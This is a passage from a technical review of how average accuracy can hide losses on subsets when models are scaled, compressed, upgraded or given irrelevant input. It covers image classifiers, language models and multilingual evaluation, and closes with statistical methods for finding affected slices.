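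Results are less reassuring on tests with two shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, and so can classify photographs without training for the task. One of their tests, UrbanCars, asks whether a car is a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. Its makers pasted the cars onto city or country backgrounds and added a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object form eight groups, and the hardest cases are cars whose background and object both suggest the wrong answer.

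Across all 194 models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and ImageNet accuracy was 0.68. With worst-group accuracy it was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. The researchers also compared models that differed only in size:

| Effect of a larger model | Mean change | Comparisons up / down |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 / 1 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 / 16 |
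| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 / 13 |

In one pair of models, the larger had higher ImageNet accuracy (83.0% versus 82.3%) and higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA (86.0% versus 84.4%), but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 31.2%, compared with 76.8% for the smaller model. A developer who chose between them by ImageNet accuracy, or even by worst-group accuracy on a test with one shortcut, such as CelebA, would pick the larger model.

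But the mean loss of 4.22 points is weak evidence that larger models are generally worse. The 26 changes on UrbanCars range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, with a standard deviation of about 24. Even if the changes were independent, their mean would have a standard error of almost 5 points. They aren't independent, because they include every pair of sizes within 11 sets of models. In the pair above, the larger model did better at a lower image resolution, with a worst-group accuracy of 52.0% compared with 46.1% for the smaller one. The comparisons do show that a higher ImageNet score is almost no help in predicting worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

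The amount of training data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy, at 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of the data. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differ in design, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

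### Gaps between regions of the world

A group can also fall behind others while its own accuracy rises. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on DollarStreet, a set of household photographs from 54 countries. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on photographs from both Europe and Africa. But accuracy rose almost twice as fast on the European photographs, so the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

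A newer model was therefore usually an improvement for a user in Africa. In the four-cell table, the African photographs had more positive flips than negative ones, and the European photographs had an even larger surplus of positive flips. The average overstated the progress in Africa but did not hide a decline there.

Part of the tripling is also unavoidable, because a model that recognizes almost nothing has low accuracy everywhere and so can't have a large gap between regions. ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP-family model had a gap of 17.0, so most of the widening happened among weaker models. On GeoDE, a second set of household photographs from around the world, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions. Richards and colleagues found no sign there, either, that progress on ImageNet was closing the gap.

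More recent work suggests that the gap has at least stopped growing in some model families. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports a slightly smaller difference between income levels on Dollar Street than its predecessor had. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, with the same amount of computation, reduced differences in error rates between groups.

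The effect on recognizing objects was small, however. For their largest model, the error rate on Dollar Street fell from 48.6% to 47.4%, not much more than on ImageNet, where it fell from 25.6% to 24.9%. The model improved more at guessing where a photograph came from, with errors on Dollar Street falling from 59.1% to 53.7%. That is evidence that it had learned more about what different places look like, which is a different skill from recognizing the objects in them.

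Wang and colleagues also examined a common way of raising benchmark scores, keeping only the training images that an existing model classifies as matching their texts. They found that this filter disproportionately removes material from less represented cultures, even with 100 billion examples. Filtering may therefore help on one test and hurt on another. If Sarridis and colleagues are right, it improved results for the worst group on UrbanCars, but it also reduces the cultural diversity of what the model learns from.

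### Matching the remedy to the cause

In most of these cases, a developer has to choose one training setting for all classes and chooses it by average accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues found that the best single lower bound for cropping gave an average accuracy of 77.29%, while using each class's accuracy at its own best setting gave an average of 79.37%. No single network reaches the higher figure, and it is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of several noisy results for every class. Still, much of the two-point difference probably exists because different classes do best with different amounts of cropping.

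Because the causes differ, a remedy for one may be useless for another. The barn spider class needed better labels, and retraining the network would not have helped. The wheel class needed milder cropping of car images. For shortcuts, Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding examples from the large groups worked much better for large models than giving extra weight to the small groups. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group.

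Where the training data lack certain kinds of photographs, adding them can help everyone. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on photographs from DollarStreet:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Largest regional gap before | Largest regional gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
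| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The rest of the network stayed the same, so it must already have been extracting most of the information needed to recognize these objects. The gain on DollarStreet is partly due to training on images from the same collection as the test, but accuracy also rose on GeoDE, which the model had not been trained on.

Training a model to avoid shortcuts can also lower its accuracy on some examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on questions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the share of such questions in the training data grew, both models got better at new questions of this kind and worse at ordinary ones.

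## Language models whose benchmark scores hold while individual answers change

A language model's score on a multiple-choice benchmark is the same kind of average as an image classifier's accuracy. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 questions from 57 subjects, each with four options. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so its score is top-1 accuracy with four labels. Accuracy on law questions can therefore fall sharply with little effect on the overall score, just as accuracy on rock crabs can.

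### Flips in compressed models

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the flip rate for compressed language models, which is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested chat models on seven benchmarks after applying six quantisation schemes. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original 16-bit models', but the flip rate reached 13.6%. Only one scheme, which stored the weights as 8-bit numbers and left the other calculations at 16 bits, changed almost no answers. Counting changes from one wrong option to another would raise the flip rates on MMLU by 43%.

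Hard benchmarks had more flips than easy ones. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of MMLU answers, depending on the model, but only 3% to 6% of answers on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. Removing layers had a similar effect to quantisation. As more layers were removed, the flip rate on MMLU rose almost linearly while accuracy hardly changed.

### Why gains and losses nearly balance

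The nearly unchanged accuracy is puzzling because so many flips would be expected to lower it. On a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only a one in three chance of becoming right, if the other options are equally likely. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the difference in probability between the model's two most probable options. Quantisation changes all the probabilities slightly, which is more likely to change the answer when the margin is small. Margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong. For the chat version of Llama-2-70B, the average margin on MMLU was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, and 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

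Let $A$ be the accuracy before compression, $c$ the share of right answers that change, $w$ the share of wrong answers that change, and $h$ the share of changed wrong answers that land on the right option. Then

$$\text{net change} = (1 - A)\,w\,h - A\,c$$

If $A$ is 60%, the model loses 0.6 × 5.0 = 3.0 points from right answers that change. If wrong answers changed at the same rate, and a third of those changes landed on the right option, the model would gain back 0.7 points. At the actual rate of 13.2%, it gains back 1.8 points, so accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If half of the changes landed on the right option, accuracy would fall by 0.4 points. Dutta and colleagues report that the share landing on the right option is typically above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. The right option is probably often the model's second choice, as it is for image classifiers.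 The smaller margins of wrong answers therefore explain much, but not all, of the balance between gains and losses.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) tested the margin explanation on a small model that chooses among named options. After its weights were rounded to 4 bits, a randomly chosen decision that changed had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen one that didn't 91% of the time. Answers can also flip without any change to the model, but rerunning the original with other batch sizes changed none of 2,294 decisions. Margins predicted flips less well when layers were deleted. A simple model of how margins shift predicted flip rates on new items to within 1.1 points for rounding, but was off by up to 9 points for the other methods, including deletion.

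The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on items like those in the model's training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. A developer who tests a compressed model only on familiar material may therefore see only a fraction of the changes. This case is extreme because the model scored near chance on the public questions and probably had small margins on them before compression.

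If margins explain most flips, the correct answers at risk are those the original model chose by a small margin. These questions were already hard for it, and many of the gains also occur on questions like these.

### Do the flips matter?

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter because people mostly use these models to write text, and multiple-choice accuracy may be a poor guide to how well they do that. They tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. The chat version of Llama-2-70B dropped from 7.43 to 7.06 with 8-bit quantisation and to 7.02 with 4-bit, though its MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's. When a prompt required every sentence to start with an A, the 4-bit model wrote several sentences with the second word capitalised.

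However, the score of the smaller Llama-2-13B rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under the same 4-bit scheme. The researchers attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, which could equally explain part of the losses. They also chose the written examples because they showed problems, and they describe flips as only a warning sign that may not lead to visible harm.

Some papers now report flips alongside accuracy, including *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images. Its accuracy figures also show how averaging several benchmarks dilutes a loss on one of them. Simple rounding of Qwen3-VL-8B's weights to 4 bits lowered its average accuracy over five benchmarks from 76.6% to 74.1%. Most of the drop came from a test of reading text in images, where accuracy fell from 86.2% to 75.8%. Accuracy on each of the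 other four changed by no more than about two points.

### Irrelevant text before a question

Changing the input, like changing the model, can improve some answers and worsen others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 21,000 characters of meaningless text, made up of random strings of three to eight letters, before benchmark questions. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, with up to 500 questions from each, which gave the 32 comparisons that Reynolds summarised. Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it (twice with each of ten different texts).

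Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without the text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with text $j$ of $M$. The change on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two further measures. Instability ignores the direction of each change:

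$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the questions that lost most. If $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(N)}$ are the changes in ascending order and $m$ is a tenth of $N$, rounded up, then

$$\text{worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a model's score falls by 50 points on one of ten questions, rises by 10 points on five and stays the same on four. The average change is zero, the instability is 10 points and the worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

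Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 16 points, and picking the worst tenth picks out the unlucky differences. To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which both sets of answers came from the runs without the text. They then subtracted the average result from the measured values. For gpt-5.5 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the measured degradation was 28.9 points, and 16.8 of those were noise. The table gives some of the corrected results, in percentage points except for the accuracies:

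| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.5 | SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | SimpleQA | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

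On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Mistral-Large-3 lost 1.8 points on average and 51.6 points on the worst tenth of questions. That tenth alone would have lowered the average by about 5.2 points, but gains on other questions offset roughly two thirds of the loss. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite became much more accurate on GPQA overall but still lost 21.5 points on its worst tenth. The most stable model without reasoning was gpt-5.5, whose worst tenth lost at most 12.2 points on any of the four benchmarks.

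Subtracting an average noise floor is a rough correction, so Zhang and colleagues also used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure its loss. The second method gave higher losses in 31 of the 32 comparisons, including 58.0 points for Mistral-Large-3 on SimpleQA and 15.6 for gpt-5.5 on GPQA. The losses in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

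### Different questions for different models

The affected questions barely overlap between models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the worst tenth is 50 of 500 questions. Two models' worst tenths share about eight questions on average, compared with about five expected by chance. The average correlation between two models' changes is 0.00.

Each model's changes were fairly consistent, so noise can't explain them. When one model's answers on MMLU-Pro were split into halves, the correlation between the changes in each half was between 0.60 and 0.87. A real subset of answers gets worse, but it differs for each model, so nobody can identify it in advance from the questions alone. Answers to questions that other models flagged as ambiguous didn't change more than the rest.

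The model's own answers are a little more informative. When gpt-5.4 sometimes got a question right and sometimes wrong without the text, its accuracy on that question tended to change more with the text. The correlation was 0.66 when the researchers calculated both quantities from the same answers, but only 0.21 when they used separate answers, so most of the apparent relationship was shared noise. This uncertainty barely predicted whether accuracy on a question would rise or fall.

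Most of the models answered without reasoning first, so the results are less relevant to products that use reasoning. Even a low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures for gpt-5.4. Prompting gpt-4.1 to work step by step cut its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA, where most errors are wrong facts rather than wrong calculations, it cut the same loss only from 11.8 points to 7.6. More reasoning didn't always help further, and some questions still got much worse at the highest effort.

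Training that improves a model can also make it less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared the base version of gemma-4-12B with the version further trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the loss that irrelevant text caused in the worst tenth also rose, from 24.5 points to 40.7. Part of this increase may reflect the higher accuracy, since a model that answers more questions correctly has more correct answers to lose.

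### Three upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Xu and Wu measured what happens when a customer replaces one commercial model with its successor. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same settings for each. The test had 900 items: 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered each item 50 times at medium reasoning effort, giving 135,000 answers.

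They counted an item as reliably improved or regressed only if its share of right answers moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant, after a correction for testing many items. In 1,000 simulations, they shuffled the answers to each item between the two models, which removes any real difference. The criteria flagged no items in at least 95% of these simulations, so noise can't explain the following results:

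| Benchmark | Upgrade | Average change (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 5.4 to 5.5 | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| SuperGPQA | 5.5 to Sol | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 5.4 to Sol | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Omni-MATH hard | 5.4 to 5.5 | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Omni-MATH hard | 5.5 to Sol | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Omni-MATH hard | 5.4 to Sol | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
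| IFBench | 5.4 to 5.5 | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| IFBench | 5.5 to Sol | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| IFBench | 5.4 to Sol | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has both improvements and regressions. In the six of nine cases where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items got reliably worse. The largest average gain, 7.3 points on Omni-MATH hard, came with regressions on 6.0% of items. That is only six problems, so the percentage could be quite different on a larger sample.

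The averages also hid where progress had stopped. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, accuracy on SuperGPQA rose by 8.4 points on questions labeled easy, 2.7 on those labeled medium and 0.1 on those labeled hard. Some losses seem to have been concentrated in particular subjects. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on medicine fell by 3.2 points while overall accuracy rose by 2.3, but there were only 57 medical questions.

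A developer who ran each model once would identify regressions much less accurately. Xu and Wu randomly drew one answer per model for each item and counted the flips. Across the nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were on items that had reliably regressed. Another 115 reliable regressions didn't show up as right-to-wrong flips. A single pair of answers cannot be statistically significant, so none of the 457 reliable changes, in either direction, would have met the criteria.

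These percentages aren't typical of all benchmarks, because the researchers chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent. They did this because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change. In a trial with 30 MMLU-Pro questions, the models answered only two inconsistently enough to be useful. A customer whose tasks are mostly easy for both models should expect fewer regressions.

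### When the loss depends on the scoring rule

IFBench has two official scoring methods. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring first removes some surface formatting. When Sol replaced GPT-5.5, accuracy fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 points under loose scoring.

The failure counts are consistent with this. Out of 15,000 answers per model, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while other wrong answers hardly changed, from 4,528 to 4,534. The added format failures make up 3.9% of answers, as much as the entire fall under strict scoring.

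Whether this is a real loss depends on how the answers are used. A program that expects an exact format will fail more often with the new model, while a person reading the answers may not notice the change. A developer should choose a scoring rule that matches the intended use before deciding whether an upgrade made anything worse.

### Which facts compression removes

Researchers have often suggested that compression hurts rare cases most, as Hooker and colleagues did for pruned image classifiers. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found a different pattern for facts. They compressed three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters by quantisation and pruning, using 35 settings for each, and tested them on PopQA, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions about people, places and other things. They divided the questions into three equal groups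 by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

For each group $g$ they calculated the share of its original accuracy that remained after compression, and compared this with the same share for all questions:

$$r_g = \frac{A_{g,\text{after}}}{A_{g,\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{relative shift}_g = r_g - r$$

The least popular group of questions kept a larger share of its accuracy than the full set did in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and setting, and the most popular group kept a smaller share in 92. The differences from the overall share were at most 5.3 points with three standard 4-bit quantisation methods, but they could be large with pruning. With one type of pruning, the share kept for rare facts was 23 to 40 points above the overall share.

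The models still got well-known facts right most often, except where compression had destroyed nearly all accuracy. For example, suppose that accuracy falls from 50% to 40% on well-known facts and from 15% to 13.5% on rare ones. The models lose a fifth of their accuracy on well-known facts and only a tenth on rare ones, but they still get well-known facts right almost three times as often.

In this example, well-known facts also lose more in absolute terms, 10 points compared with 1.5. A group that starts with higher accuracy and keeps a smaller share of it always loses more points. On PopQA, well-known facts therefore usually lost more by both the absolute and relative measures, whereas in the CelebA experiments the group with the larger loss depended on the measure.

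The contradiction with the earlier claim is smaller than it seems. A model can lose only facts it knew, and it knew few of the rare ones. The rare questions it got right may also have been unusually easy to guess, such as a person's country when their name suggests it, though Wu and colleagues didn't test this. Finally, rare facts are a different kind of subset from rare features in images.

The result is also weaker on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail, which covers films, books, academic work and general knowledge. The share retained was higher for rare facts than overall in 93 of 105 cases, but lower for well-known facts than overall in only 49. So there is good evidence against a general rule that compression erases rare facts first, but not enough to conclude that it erases well-known facts first.

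Even mild compression, which seemed nearly harmless by standard measures, turned 22% to 35% of the previously right answers on PopQA into wrong ones. (The paper's formula divides by all questions, but its figures of 85% to 99% for strong compression are possible only as a share of the previously right answers.) After mild or moderate compression, the models' median confidence in these newly wrong answers was around 0.4 to 0.6, so users couldn't rely on low confidence to spot them.

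Wu and colleagues also found opposite changes cancelling out in a test of gender stereotypes, leaving the overall score almost the same. One 3-bit quantisation method raised a model's preference for the stereotypical sentence by about 6 points when the pronoun was male and lowered it by about 4 points when the pronoun was female.

### Losses by language

Many language models serve users in dozens of languages, so an average score across languages, or a test in English alone, could hide a loss in one of them. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, quantised four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. On the largest model, a simple 4-bit method lowered automatic test scores by 0.7% in languages written in the Latin alphabet and by 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Scores fell most in Korean, by 2.9%. Losses tended to be larger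 in languages with less text in a public web collection, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data.

With a better 4-bit method, automatic scores in Japanese fell by 1.7%, while human ratings fell by 16.0%. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the harm, but the two percentages measure different things. The human figure is based on how often raters preferred the quantised model's answer to the original's, with 50% meaning no difference. A fall of 16.0% means that they preferred it 42% of the time, which is a modest disadvantage and, with 150 prompts, only about two standard errors from 50%.

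The human ratings also don't support the idea that quality falls more in languages with non-Latin scripts. On the same prompts, ratings fell by 16.6% in French, 4.6% in both Spanish and Korean, and 7.4% in English. The average fall was nearly the same for French and Spanish (10.6%) as for Japanese and Korean (10.3%).

Harsher quantisation of smaller models has clearer effects. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, stored the weights of two models with about 3 billion parameters at 3 bits, using only English text to tune the process. Thomas measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next in a text. For Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity grew by a factor of 4.37 in Arabic but only 1.35 in English. Accuracy on a translated version of MMLU gives a more complicated picture. The last two rows follow from the accuracies, and chance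 is 25% because there are four options:

| Qwen2.5-3B | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in perplexity | 1.35 times | 3.04 times | 3.49 times |
| Accuracy before | 64.7% | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy after | 41.8% | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| Loss in points | 22.9 | 21.4 | 21.9 |
| Share of accuracy lost | 35% | 41% | 44% |
| Share of accuracy above chance lost | 58% | 79% | 88% |

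English lost slightly more percentage points than the other two languages. But Japanese and Korean started lower and ended close to chance, so the model became almost useless for such questions in Korean while keeping some ability in English. The share of above-chance accuracy lost shows this difference better than the drop in points. An average would still have shown the damage, because accuracy fell by more than 20 points in all three languages.

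Thomas then added a small correction for each language, trained on 256 samples of text. On average, it recovered 28% of the accuracy lost in the other languages for Qwen2.5-3B and 17% for Llama-3.2-3B. But it reversed more of the perplexity increase for Llama than for Qwen, so perplexity was a poor guide to how much accuracy was recovered.

Larger models may be less vulnerable. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports that quantising Llama 3.3 70B caused no disproportionate loss in languages other than English, even when the weights to preserve were chosen using English text. Choosing them using text in other languages brought no significant benefit. The study tested only one model with one family of methods, so it doesn't conflict with the results for 3-bit models.

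When compression hurts some languages more than others, the difference may be limited to one task. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested compressed models on business tasks and compared the change in English with the change in other languages. The difference was significant in 9 of 40 comparisons. English fared better in all 9, and 8 of them came from one task, writing domain descriptions. The average gap on that task was 22.7 points, compared with at most 2.7 on the other tasks scored in points. Part of this gap comes from the task itself, because a model can fail by leaving the opening phrase in English, which is an error only when the description should be in another language.

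Further training can also affect languages unequally. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared base models with versions that had been trained further, usually to make them better assistants. The further training lowered scores on a test of linguistic ability at every level of text availability, and the loss was larger in languages with little text.

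Switching to a model with a different base may be even riskier. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) examined how much accuracy 25 models lose outside English. In nine languages, groups of models built on different bases were within 1.1 points of each other. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points on average, while the other groups lost 4.0 to 4.6. The study compared different models, not one model before and after a change, but a developer who switched bases could see the same difference. An 11-point gap in Tamil shrinks to only 0.8 points when averaged over the study's 14 languages.

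## Finding the affected subset and telling a real loss from noise

The gap in Tamil was easy to find because the test was already divided by language. A loss is harder to find when nobody has labeled the examples it affects. Searching for it also creates a statistical problem, because if enough subsets are checked, some will appear to have become much worse just by chance.

### Sorting by known labels

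The simplest method is to calculate the change in accuracy for every class or group and look at the largest losses. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes an interactive tool that does this for compressed models. It lists classes or single images, shows each compressed model's results beside the original's, and lets the user sort by the difference.

Eight people who work on compression tried the tool on a set of image classifiers. One of them sorted the classes by loss and found that accuracy on stoves had dropped by 22%, while overall accuracy had dropped by only a few percent. In the stove photographs whose labels had changed, the participant saw a possible link with microwaves and worried that the compressed model was using one appliance to recognize the other. Many of the other new mistakes seemed acceptable, such as labeling a photograph "coffee pot"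 when it showed both a stove and a coffee pot.

### Subsets that nobody labeled

Sorting finds only the subsets that someone has labeled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognized subsets on which a model may do much worse. Its clearest example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and then labeled all the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain.

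The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model was worst at finding the untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

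This is evidence that one model is weak on a subset, not that a change caused a loss. But a developer could use the new labels to check whether an update had made the model worse on the untreated cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried listing the subtypes of a condition in advance. A hip fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Listing subtypes can't reveal one that the list's writer didn't think of, and reviewing errors depends on someone noticing a pattern.

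In the third approach, an algorithm grouped the X-rays by the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final scores. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the two could probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method barely separated the subtypes a radiologist had already identified.

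An unlabeled subset may also lie within a single class. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a class in which a model gets 95% of one subtype right and 10% of another. If the second subtype is a tenth of the class, accuracy on the class is still 86.5%. If accuracy on both subtypes was 95% before an update caused this failure, the class has lost 8.5 points, or about four images in an ImageNet class of 50. The calculations below show that a class can easily lose that many by chance.

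### Disagreements and low margins

Comparing two models' predictions gives a list of candidate examples without needing group labels. PIEs are one version of this. In a case study on CelebA, Boggust and colleagues sorted the faces by how much the error rate on each changed after 99% pruning. Many of those at the top had silver hair or hair partly hidden by headwear. A person still has to find what the images have in common, and some will be on the list only because the models differ at random.

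Margins can identify candidates even before the change, because answers that a model chose narrowly are the most likely to flip. A language model that writes out its answer has no single margin, so Kübler and colleagues measured how consistently it answered instead. They had Llama-3.1 8B answer each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness. It was either always right or always wrong on 5,604 questions. The other 6,428 contained 86% of the flips that 4-bit weights later caused.

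Selecting low-margin questions is an easy way to focus testing on those whose answers are most likely to change, but a low margin doesn't define a group that anyone could describe to a user.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods try to find such groups automatically. A "slice" is a subset with something recognizable in common, such as stop signs in snow. In the formal definition in *Domino* (2022), an early method of this kind, a model does worse on slice $S$ if

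$$E[\ell \mid S = 1] < E[\ell \mid S = 0] - \epsilon$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, $S = 1$ marks the examples in the slice and $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that matters for the application. The algorithm has to find the slices from the examples, their labels and the model's predictions. Domino represents every image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and clusters the embeddings in a way that takes the model's errors into account. A person then looks at each cluster and tries to put into words what its images share.

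In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly identify, from slices, a group on which a model does badly. They showed 15 participants 40 slices from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, computed for a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. For comparison, they also showed random samples of the model's errors. For each set of images, participants wrote down a group on which they thought the model did badly.

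The researchers then searched for other photographs that fit each description, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on them. Participants were right more often with the two algorithms than with random errors, so the algorithms do help. But different people often described the same slice differently. The number of images in a slice that fit the description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct, although a study of this size could miss a weak association.

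A consistent-looking slice can mislead because the algorithm chose its images partly because the model got them wrong. Suppose a slice contains 20 stop signs that the model missed, all in snow. The model may have detected hundreds of other stop signs in snow that the algorithm left out of the slice. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) raises this objection and proposes starting with a description instead, then finding all the examples that fit it. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes a check as part of its search. It forms hypotheses about where a model fails, uses a vision-language model to find the matching image regions, and tests each hypothesis statistically.

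Recent work on medical images returns to the problem of missing labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for subgroups in images with incomplete records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) analyzes the images' frequency content rather than clustering embeddings, because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how an X-ray was taken. If poor exposure causes the network to classify a diseased lung as healthy, the X-ray's embedding may resemble that of any other missed case, and clustering won't reveal that exposure was the cause.

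All these methods look for slices where one model is weak. To find losses caused by an update, a developer can run both versions on every slice found, or search for slices among the negative flips. The second approach is more direct, but it worsens the selection problem.

### Examples chosen because they became wrong

A subset defined as "the examples that became wrong" has lost all its accuracy by definition. Suppose two versions of a language model are equally good, each with an 80% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 questions. If each version answers once, about 160 questions will go from right to wrong, and accuracy on them will appear to fall from 100% to zero. If both versions answer those 160 questions again, each will get about 80% right.

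The developer therefore has to measure the loss on results that were not used to choose the subset. For a language model, these can be new answers to the same questions. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same photograph, so the developer needs new photographs or newly trained networks. New photographs of stoves test whether this particular model got worse at recognizing stoves, while new training runs test whether the same compression method would reduce accuracy on stoves again.

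The same caution applies when a developer picks the worst class, even though a class isn't defined by its errors. Consider 1,000 classes of 50 images each and a change that flips 10% of the results at random, half in each direction. No class has really become better or worse. The standard deviation of a class's net change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{50}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

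where $f$ is the flip rate and $n$ the number of images in the class. Among 1,000 classes, about two will lose at least seven images, so the worst class will typically be down by about 14 points. A developer who reports only that class will describe a large loss that doesn't exist. On new images, its expected change is zero.

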